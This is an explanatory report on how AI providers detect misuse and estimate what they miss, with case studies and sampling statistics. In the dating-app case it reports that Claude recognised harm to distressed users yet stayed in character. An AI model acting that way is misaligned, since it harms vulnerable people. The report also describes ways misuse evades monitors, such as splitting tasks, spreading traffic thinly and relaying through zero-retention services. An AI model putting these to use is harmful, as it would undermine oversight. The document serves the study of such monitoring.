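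As one possible safeguard for a government-mandated system, de Mello Barreto suggests scanning only for predefined signs of catastrophic risks, such as attempts to build biological weapons. This would keep most users' ordinary conversations from being singled out, but the system could not search for unforeseen misuse, as Clio was built to do. It would not have flagged, for example, hundreds of harmless-looking requests for search-engine keywords.

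## Documented cases of misuse that went unnoticed

Providers publish accounts of some of the misuse they eventually catch. A few are detailed enough to show what a monitor could read while the misuse was happening, but many leave out how long it lasted or what led to its detection.

### Distillation through thousands of accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicit distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax had over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000.

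Anthropic gives an example, similar to the prompts it saw, that instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. Any consultancy might send such a prompt. An output-only monitor would have found competent analysis, and a content monitor would have found a reasonable request for it. The prompt was suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A monitor that checks one exchange at a time cannot detect this pattern.

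Anthropic also identified each company using evidence outside the text. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its traffic harder to recognise as one campaign, but the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. It caught that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but does not state how long any of the three campaigns had been running before it detected them.

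The distillation traffic averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which is not much for a programmer who uses Claude every day. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

The campaigns continued after February. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further distillation by seven Chinese companies, including the original three, and gives totals for five of them.

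| Company | Period counted | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 |

Anthropic counted exchanges during these periods, but a campaign may have started earlier. The figures also don't reliably measure how fast distillation grew after February, because Anthropic strengthened its detection in the meantime.

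Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. A simple volume check might have flagged that. Other campaigns spread their traffic much more thinly. Xiaomi's averaged about 13 requests per account per day. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Some accounts were surely busier than average, but no per-account limit could have stopped traffic like this without also stopping many ordinary customers.

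The Moonshot requests are unusual because the people who wrote them did nothing wrong. They were Moonshot's customers and believed they were using its model, Kimi. Moonshot silently forwarded their requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A monitor reading the requests would have found ordinary use, since only their route was suspicious. Moonshot then tried to extract the reasoning behind Claude's answers, which did leave traces in the text, and Anthropic has built classifiers that look for such attempts.

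The campaigns continued even after detection. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in that second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because all three companies bought access from the same resellers. Linking accounts through shared infrastructure can therefore make separate operations look like one. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one.

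Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, and other companies corroborated some of its February attributions. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its February post cites the campaigns in support of US export controls on advanced chips, which Anthropic has long backed. Both publications give totals and descriptions but no logs that an outsider could check. It is therefore easier to accept that many accounts acted together than to accept every detail about who directed them.

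### Propaganda, fraud and procurement

The September report also covers cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, scams, weapons and biology. The table compares five of its cases.

| Operation | What the text looked like | How long it ran | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Mostly local journalism | Not stated | A tip from outside investigators |
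| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets written to seem spontaneous | Not stated | A tip from OpenAI |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Openly fabricated stories | Not stated | An internal investigation, signal not stated |
| A network of dating apps | Companion role-play | At least two weeks | Not stated |
| Purchasing for Russian defence customers | Price requests and tender documents | Not stated | Not stated |

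Most of the Central African material read as if a local journalist had written it, so a monitor that looked at one article at a time would have had little to flag. But the same user, a Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, also had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. When Claude pointed out the political weighting in a system for scoring staff, the user kept the weighting but relabelled it in neutral terms. Claude refused outright when the user asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them.

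All of this evidence was in the text, yet Anthropic began its review only after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, which investigate Russian influence operations. Anthropic does not state whether its classifiers had flagged any of the account's earlier conversations, so either the classifiers missed evidence they could have detected or nobody followed up on a flag. The articles themselves were the only part that text monitoring could not have identified as misuse.

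The Bangladeshi operator hid even less. The program that generated the stories was called "fake_news_3.py", and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The operator's 29 accounts produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories before Anthropic banned them. A content monitor could have recognised this misuse from almost any of the prompts. The purchasing operation was less obvious. Anthropic describes its individual requests as mundane, but the user also had Claude write briefings to a director that openly discussed how to get around European trade controls.

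In these three cases, most exchanges may have looked ordinary, but each account as a whole contained a fairly plain statement of its purpose. That is a good reason to read an account's history, and it suggests that some misuse goes unnoticed for long periods even though nobody has hidden it well.

The Kenyan case is less clear. The user told Claude to make political posts look like spontaneous public opinion, but used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. A monitor that flagged the template would also flag a lot of marketing. Anthropic found the account through a tip from OpenAI, which had found someone returning to its own service after a ban. De Mello Barreto recommends this kind of cooperation.

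The dating apps come closest to a complete blind spot for monitoring. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps and claimed that everyone on them was real, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Once these people had used up their allowance, they had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio also hired real people for video calls, which made the apps more convincing.

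Anthropic found that the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any conversation. Many companies legitimately offer AI companions. This app was fraudulent because of its advertising, which Anthropic had no reason to see, so a better classifier applied to the same conversations would not have helped much.

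In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, however, Claude's reasoning showed that it recognised the harm, yet it stayed in character. Some of these exchanges were with people who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its replies might have caught these exchanges, and a few flags could have been enough to prompt an investigation. Anthropic says it often disrupts accounts like these through general checks for account abuse, because most of them belonged to known resale networks, but it does not say what revealed this scheme.

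### Biological research

In biology, it is often hard to tell whether a case is misuse. Anthropic describes five research projects that could support weapons development but does not claim that the scientists meant harm.

One researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan and write up work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's stricter biology classifiers block this kind of work and could have recognised it from the text, but they did not cover the models the researcher used, which were among Anthropic's weakest and had lighter safeguards. Extending the classifiers to more models would address this gap but hinder some legitimate users. Anthropic judged that the models had given mostly clerical help, so its decision to protect the stronger models first seems to have limited the damage.

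In two other projects, researchers worked on venoms and toxins, and the classifier let nearly all of this work through, as Anthropic had designed it to. It is meant to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons, while these researchers were designing new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons. Most of the warning signs concerned the researchers and their programmes. For example, both projects had state support, and one researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain agents vague in progress reports. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot be the only safeguard in such areas, and that providers also need information about accounts and institutions.

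In a fourth case, in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The classifier also blocked all the related exchanges, but staff kept investigating because the application named a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention, so an aggregate tool like Clio would have had no stored text to search.

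Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator was back within days.

Anthropic has also searched more systematically, examining 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though starting from these institutions raised the base rate of misuse among the accounts it examined.

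### Cyberattacks and stolen accounts

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a suspected state-sponsored group used AI to carry out highly autonomous cyberattacks. By September 2026 it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Its September report mentions the original campaign briefly as a precedent, but omits how long it lasted and what signal exposed it. The newer attacks in the report give some idea of what a monitor has to read.

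Much of the traffic consists of scanning networks, testing passwords and running commands. Security firms send similar requests when they test a client's defences with permission, and some of the attackers used publicly available tools made for such tests. Attackers and testers differ in whether they have permission, which the text of a request often does not show.

Account history can also mislead. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, news outlets and think tanks, entirely through stolen API keys (codes that let software use a model at a customer's expense). The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks. In such cases the account history mixes the attacker's activity with the customer's, and the payment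 records point to the innocent customer. Anthropic does not state what exposed either attacker. The owner of a stolen key may well be the first to notice, if the bill is higher than usual.

The report also describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build software for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine of the ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently when the operator split the work into smaller tasks. The Magnet simulations produced similar results.

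When a provider notices such work late, a ban cannot take back what the user has already obtained. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to design a system that lets Mali's intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban on the account ended the design work but not the surveillance, because the finished system runs on the agency's own computers with a local model.

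### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

Content monitoring had worked on that account. O'Leary (2026) wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system detected it in June 2025, and that human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account for a violation but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

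The letter does not describe the conversations. According to one lawsuit, the automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Without the text of the conversations, an outsider cannot judge how clear the danger was to someone reading them in June 2025, before anybody knew what would follow.

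Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and people present at the shooting filed 30 more complaints in September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police. They also allege that company leaders vetoed this recommendation (Claims Journal, 2026). The September plaintiffs blame the public relations and policy team, led by Chris Lehane.

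OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told Bond that Lehane had no part in the original decision, that the investigators report to Kwon himself, and that neither politics nor public relations played any role. The remarks Bond quotes do not address whether the investigators recommended a referral. According to Futurism, OpenAI argues that its leaders, unlike its concerned safety staff, did not believe the conversations pointed to an imminent threat.

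In both versions the failure came after detection, but the remedies differ. If the reviewers applied a rule that was too strict, OpenAI needed a better rule. If executives overruled investigators who had judged the danger correctly, a better rule might help little unless OpenAI also changed who makes the decision. The courts may establish which version is closer to the truth.

The second failure was in account linking. After the ban, the attacker opened another ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the police had released her name, and then passed it on to them. O'Leary does not say when the attacker opened the account, so it may have been active for up to eight months.

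It is also unclear what she wrote there. If the new conversations were as violent as the old ones, the automated system should have flagged them even without identifying her. If they were milder, the system would have needed the link to the first account to interpret them. Recognising returning users who were banned over violence is one of a monitor's more efficient tasks, because the base rate among them is much higher than among users in general.

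The plaintiffs dispute that OpenAI made any real attempt to keep her out. According to Futurism, they allege that the company tells banned users how to open a new account, so "there were no safeguards to evade". If that is right, the second account resulted more from company policy than from a technical failure.

In the letter, OpenAI said it had since made its referral criteria more flexible and would now refer the account to the police. It also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning offenders, and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. Reassessing the thresholds might help with accounts that no system has flagged, but the other changes apply to people OpenAI has already identified.

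Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. AP reports that David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the new criteria "cold comfort" for the families. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. But the police had already dealt with the attacker several times over her mental health, so they had information that OpenAI lacked, and a referral would have let them combine it with what OpenAI knew.

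### How much people can review

At Tumbler Ridge, the flag did reach a person. Many other flags may not, because a provider's staff have time to read only so many conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the reviewers who handle possible plans to harm others as "a small team". In a statement on privacy, OpenAI also says it plans to automate detection fully and let only the most serious cases reach "a small, highly vetted team". Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to go through millions of messages and cannot keep up.

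A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each conversation and works eight hours a day without a break can read 48 conversations a day. The monitor described at the beginning, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% on a service with 100 million conversations a day, produces about 100,000 false flags daily. Reading the false flags alone would take nearly 2,100 reviewers. At a rate of 0.01%, about 210 would be enough, but the monitor would need a higher threshold and would miss more real cases.

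When reviewers fall behind, a correct flag may sit in a queue until it is too late to act on. It still counts as a detection in the statistics, even though a flag that nobody opened does not help the victim.

Small teams also have to choose what to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material while some users were sinking into delusions. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and it did not see how common disturbing conversations had become. Most of those users were not misusing ChatGPT, but a new type of misuse may go unnoticed in the same way because it is nobody's job to look for it.

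### Which cases become public

The documented cases include only misuse that somebody eventually noticed. In most of them, the company that noticed the misuse also decided what to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report are not typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

A company that checks for shared payment methods will find campaigns that share them, and its reports will describe how useful the check was. Campaigns that used a different payment method for each account may still be running. The cases are therefore good evidence that a signal can work, as the spam network that Clio found is for clustering, but poor evidence about which signal works best.

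Published durations probably understate how long operations last, because they leave out those not yet caught. If ten operations begin in January and the provider catches six within a month, its August report will include only durations of less than a month, even if the other four are still active. Few of the cases above have a published duration, so there is no sound way to calculate an average.

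Tips from outside reveal cases of misuse that a company's own monitoring had not yet caught. Two of the nine influence operations in the September report were discovered this way. But propaganda has to appear in public to have any effect, which gives journalists and researchers something to investigate. They have no comparable way to discover a private conversation about a pathogen. User reports do little to fill this gap. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which OpenAI answered only one of 20 reports of harmful content.

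Tumbler Ridge is different because so much of the detail came out through a government inquiry, lawsuits and the press, after people had died. The plaintiffs have their own interest in how the story is told, but they have raised questions about internal decisions that companies rarely discuss in their own reports. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them. He wants regulators to require companies to report violent threats. Such a rule would make more flagged cases public, especially those where a company saw a warning and decided not to act.

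## Estimating how much misuse is never flagged

Documented cases include only the misuse that somebody noticed, so to estimate the rest, a provider needs evidence that does not depend on its own flags.

### What reviewing flags leaves out

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations in a month. Its monitor flags 2,000 of them, and reviewers confirm that 600 are harmful, so the monitor's precision is 30%. Reviewers can't calculate its recall from the flagged conversations alone, because recall also depends on how many harmful conversations the monitor missed. If it missed 10, recall is 98%, and if it missed 60,000, recall is 1%.

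Statisticians call this problem verification bias. The term comes from medicine, where doctors may give the definitive test for a disease mainly to patients whose screening test was positive. Cases that the screening test missed then often go uncounted, so a study of only the patients who got the definitive test makes the screening test seem better at finding the disease than it is.

Social networks have the same problem. Of the hate speech Facebook removed, its software found more than 97% before any user reported it, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Mark Zuckerberg told Congress the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found, while the company's own researchers estimated that it removed less than 5% of all hate speech. Both figures would be true if, for example, Facebook found five of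 every 100 hateful posts and removed 94% of those, or 4.7% of the total.

### Sampling what the monitor did not flag

The most direct remedy is prevalence sampling, which means reviewing a random sample of all use to estimate how much of it is harmful. In the example, reviewers have already read every flagged conversation, so the provider only has to sample the other 9,998,000. Suppose reviewers read 50,000 of these and find three harmful ones:

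estimated missed cases = (3 ÷ 50,000) × 9,998,000 ≈ 600

The monitor caught 600 cases and missed about 600 more, so its estimated recall is 50%.

This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three harmful conversations in the sample, each standing for about 200 on the service. The uncertainty is usually expressed as the range of true rates reasonably compatible with finding three. If samples of this size contained 0.62 harmful conversations on average, only 2.5% of them would contain three or more. If they contained 8.77 on average, only 2.5% would contain three or fewer. Multiplying both averages by 200 gives a 95% interval of roughly 124 to 1,750 missed cases, so recall could be anywhere from about 25% to 83%.

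Even a sample with no harmful conversations in it would not be very reassuring. If the monitor had missed 600 cases, a random sample of 50,000 conversations would still contain none of them about 5% of the time, so finding none sets an upper limit of about 600 missed cases at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no missed cases, the upper limit on their rate is three divided by the sample size.

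To estimate the number of missed cases to within about 20%, reviewers would have to find nearly 100 harmful conversations, which at this rate means reading 1.6 million. A person reading 48 conversations a day would need more than 1,000 working days to read even the sample of 50,000. A provider that keeps only flagged conversations also has to draw the random sample as traffic arrives.

### Sampling the riskier conversations more heavily

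A provider can use its reviewers' time better by taking more of the sample from conversations that seem likely to be harmful, then correcting for having done so. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing service Pinterest does this every day:

1. Existing safety models give each item a risk score.
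2. The system calculates each item's chance of selection from its risk score and its number of views. A small constant in the formula gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance.
3. A language model labels the selected items according to a written policy.
4. The system divides each item's contribution to the estimate by its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much.

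In three policy areas, sampling by risk score as well as views made the share of violating items in Pinterest's sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone. The risk score affects which items are sampled but not how the language model labels them, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

In the example, suppose a risk score places 500,000 of the unflagged conversations in a riskier group that contains 480 of the 600 missed cases. The provider reviews 25,000 conversations from this group and 25,000 from the remaining 9.5 million. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is then about 235 missed cases, compared with about 350 for a plain random sample of the same size. A plain random sample would have to be more than twice as large to match that.

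A typical result would be 24 harmful conversations in the sample from the riskier group and none in the sample from the rest. Each of the 24 represents 20 harmful conversations, so the provider can be fairly confident that the monitor missed at least 300 cases and that its recall is no higher than about 66%. But the other 9.5 million conversations could contain up to 1,140 more, even though the sample of 25,000 contained none. Sampling the riskier group more heavily can therefore show that a monitor is worse than it seemed, but the provider still needs a large sample of the low-risk conversations to show that it is good.

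Larger samples can narrow the interval from both sides. The last row of the table assumes that the provider labels the whole riskier group and 500,000 of the other conversations.

| Unflagged conversations reviewed | Harmful ones found | Estimated missed cases | 95% range for missed cases | Range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 at random | 3 | 600 | 124 to 1,750 | 25% to 83% |
| 50,000 at random | 0 | 0 | up to 600 | at least 50% |
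| 1 million at random | 60 | 600 | 460 to 770 | 44% to 57% |
| 1 million, half from the riskier group | 480 and 6 | 590 | 520 to 730 | 45% to 53% |

If the risk score comes from the monitor under test, or from a model that reads the same text, the misuse it misses will mostly be in the low-risk group, where each case is hard to find and carries a large weight. In the smaller stratified sample, a single harmful conversation from that group would have added 380 to the estimate. Dobi and colleagues report that estimates at Pinterest were also sensitive to a few heavily weighted items.

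### Errors in the labels

A language model can label a million conversations, which few companies could pay people to do. Pinterest's system labels more than a million items a day at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Its F1 score was within about 0.5% of the human reviewers' score on test items that policy experts had labelled.

That accuracy may be enough for a fairly common violation, but estimating rare misuse requires much higher accuracy. Suppose a model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate labels the random sample of 50,000 conversations. It will correctly label about three conversations as harmful and wrongly label about 50 harmless ones as harmful. Counting all of these as misuse would give an estimate of more than 10,000 missed cases instead of 600.

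A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, removes the expected errors:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The correction works only if the provider knows the labelling model's error rates very precisely. If the provider assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1% but the true rate is 0.11%, the corrected estimate is about 1,700 missed cases. If the true rate is 0.09%, the same assumption gives a negative estimate.

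Having people check the 53 or so conversations that the model labelled harmful is safer and takes little more than a day at the pace above. This removes most of the false positives but does not find the harmful conversations that the model labelled harmless. Those may include the ones the monitor missed, especially if the monitor and the model read the same text and learned from similar examples.

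Human labels vary too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the measured share of Instagram views going to adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in the review process, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. The two ranges do not overlap, so they evidently account for chance in which views were sampled but not for changes in how reviewers label them.

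### Meta's measure and its critics

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published prevalence figures for years. It calculates prevalence as the percentage of content views that were views of rule-breaking material, so a post counts once each time someone views it and not at all if nobody does. Facebook (2019) compared the measure to an air-quality reading, which gives the concentration of a pollutant instead of counting its sources.

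According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company samples views and has reviewers label the content. Two people may review the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. For some violations, Meta samples more heavily in the parts of its services where they are more common. When a violation is too rare for a precise estimate, Meta gives only an upper limit, such as 0.04% of views for terrorist propaganda. At that limit, the AI service in the example could still have 4,000 harmful conversations.

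Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which Meta attributes to events in the world. Over the same period, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, after the company used language models to close gaps in enforcement. Meta reports precision separately, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. A count of removals could not have shown either change in prevalence, because removals rise both when there is more harmful content and when a company gets better at finding it.

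The main criticism is that the measure covers too little of what people experience. Arturo Béjar, a former director of engineering at Facebook, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023 (transcript in Hendrix, 2023). His written testimony, quoted in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, describes a "material gap" between Meta's narrow definition of prevalence and the distress users experience. In a company survey he gave as an example, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days (Fortune, 2023).

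This percentage is hard to compare with Meta's because it counts people, while Meta's counts views. Suppose 0.05% of views are harmful and a user sees 1,000 posts a week. If the harmful views fall at random, 39% of such users will see at least one in a given week, so the same exposure could accurately be reported as 0.05% or 39%. Meta's measure also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, where many unwanted advances presumably arrive. Béjar's criticism therefore seems right about harassment, although a survey of users depends on what people remember and how they interpret the question.

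According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), Facebook gave an outside advisory group confidential information in 2018 and 2019 about how it sampled and labelled content, so that the group could assess whether the company's published measures were accurate and meaningful. Such outside checks matter because a company can lower its prevalence figure by narrowing its rules.

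### What AI companies publish

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives totals for bans and appeals but does not estimate prevalence or recall. OpenAI's totals for police referrals and child safety reports are not comparable with Meta's figures either.

A company may measure prevalence without publishing it. Pinterest has run its system daily for more than a year, but it keeps the levels for sensitive policies confidential and reports only relative changes. Tamkin and colleagues note that AI providers face competitive pressure not to release usage data, even when releasing it would serve the public interest. Anthropic has at least some of the means to estimate prevalence, since it had a model score 500,000 random conversations when comparing Clio's results with its classifiers' flags.

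To adapt Meta's measure, an AI company would need a separate estimate for each type of misuse. Meta assumes that harm is proportional to the number of views, which is plausible for a violent video. But a request for a spam email and a request for help with a pathogen would each count as one conversation, and spam would make up almost all of a combined percentage. For the rarest and most dangerous types of misuse, the company could probably give only an upper limit.

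### Comparing what two detectors found

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate unflagged misuse without reading large numbers of harmless conversations. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch more later and check how many of the second catch are marked.

Suppose one detector finds 600 confirmed cases of misuse, a second finds 200, and 50 cases are on both lists. The first detector found 50 of the second detector's 200 cases, or 25%. If it finds 25% of all misuse, its 600 cases are a quarter of the total:

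estimated total = (600 × 200) ÷ 50 = 2,400

Together, the two detectors found 750 different cases, which leaves about 1,650 of the estimated 2,400 unflagged. Accounting only for chance, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 1,800 to 2,900. This is much narrower than the interval from the random sample of 50,000, and reviewers only have to check the flagged cases.

This precision depends on the assumption that a case the second detector finds is no more likely than any other to be on the first detector's list. The assumption usually fails for misuse detectors because some cases are easy for both to detect. A plain request for malware will probably set off two different classifiers, while an indirect one may set off neither. The easy cases increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate. If the overlap were 100 instead of 50, the estimated total would fall to 1,200.

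In the extreme case, some misuse is invisible to both detectors. Suppose there are 2,400 cases that either detector could find, plus 10,000 that neither could. The lists would still contain 600 and 200 cases with an overlap of 50, so the estimate would still be 2,400, with no sign in the three counts of the other 10,000.

The assumption is more plausible when detectors rely on different evidence. A text classifier and a system that looks for shared payment cards are less likely to flag the same cases than two text classifiers are. Tips from outside can also serve as a second list. If journalists and other companies report 40 accounts, and the provider had already flagged 10 of them, its recall on accounts of that kind is around 25%. This is weak evidence of its recall on private requests, which outsiders rarely see.

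The estimate can also be too high. If a provider bans an account as soon as the first detector flags it, the ban may prevent the second from flagging it too. This shrinks the overlap between the two lists and makes misuse seem more common than it is. Detectors that specialise in different material, such as text and images, have the same effect. A provider can avoid the first problem by running both detectors on the same stored traffic before acting on either list.

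When the detectors tend to flag the same cases, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. If that minimum is 2,400 cases and the provider has found 750, it knows that it is missing most of the misuse, even though it doesn't know how much.

### Planting test cases

A provider can also test its monitor with a known number of harmful requests. Testers send them through the live service from test accounts, without telling the reviewers which cases are theirs, and the provider counts how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 150 of 200 planted cases, its recall on them is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 81%. A random sample would need millions of real conversations to contain 200 harmful ones at the rate in the earlier example.

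Planted cases can also test what happens after a flag, which laboratory tests of a classifier leave out. The provider can measure how long the cases wait for a reviewer, how often reviewers dismiss them, and whether serious ones reach the people who decide on referrals to the police.

The result applies only to the kinds of misuse that the testers thought of and can imitate, so it does not measure how much real misuse there is. In the example, 600 confirmed cases at 75% recall would imply a total of 800, but only if real misusers were as easy to catch as the testers. If the random sample puts recall nearer 50%, the planted cases may have been too obvious. Providers also have to remove the planted cases from their statistics, because 200 extra cases would noticeably inflate a count of 600.

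### Matching the sample to the misuse

A random sample can reveal only misuse that reviewers can recognise. Suppose a spam campaign uses 400 accounts, and each sends 50 ordinary-looking requests for search-engine keywords, like those in the network that Clio found. These 20,000 conversations are 0.2% of the service's traffic, so a random sample of 50,000 contains about 100 of them. A reviewer who reads them one at a time will label all 100 harmless. The estimate stays at 600 missed cases, as it would even if reviewers read all 10 million conversations this way.

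The provider therefore has to sample units large enough to contain the evidence. A single conversation is enough to identify a plain request for malware. To find a user who splits a task across several conversations, reviewers have to sample accounts and read each one's history. To find a coordinated campaign, they also need to see which other accounts each sampled account is connected to.

To measure fake accounts, Meta samples active users instead of views, because it assumes the harm depends on how many such accounts exist, whether or not anyone sees them. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. Dobi and colleagues suggest a similar extension for Pinterest, which would sample users and then the items each one saw, to estimate how many people encountered at least one violation.

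If a provider draws random conversations and then examines the account behind each one, an account with 1,000 conversations is 1,000 times as likely to enter the sample as an account with one. The provider has to weight each account in inverse proportion to its number of conversations, or the estimate will mostly reflect its heaviest users.

Large campaigns are easy to reach by sampling accounts. If the service has a million accounts and the provider examines 5,000 of them, there is an 86% chance that at least one belongs to the campaign of 400 accounts. That one account may be enough to expose the rest if the reviewer can see its connections to them. For a group of three accounts that divide a harmful task among themselves, the chance is only 1.5%. Reading an account's history also takes much longer than reading one conversation, so the same number of reviewers can cover only a smaller sample,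 which gives a wider interval.

No company has a complete list of the campaigns on its service to sample from. It can only group accounts by the links it has found, so a campaign whose accounts it failed to link will appear in the sample as several separate, harmless customers. Testers can measure how often the company misses these links by planting campaigns, because they know which accounts they control. If they run 20 small campaigns and the company links the accounts in only five, its measured recall on campaigns like those is 25%, though it still doesn't know how many real campaigns there are.
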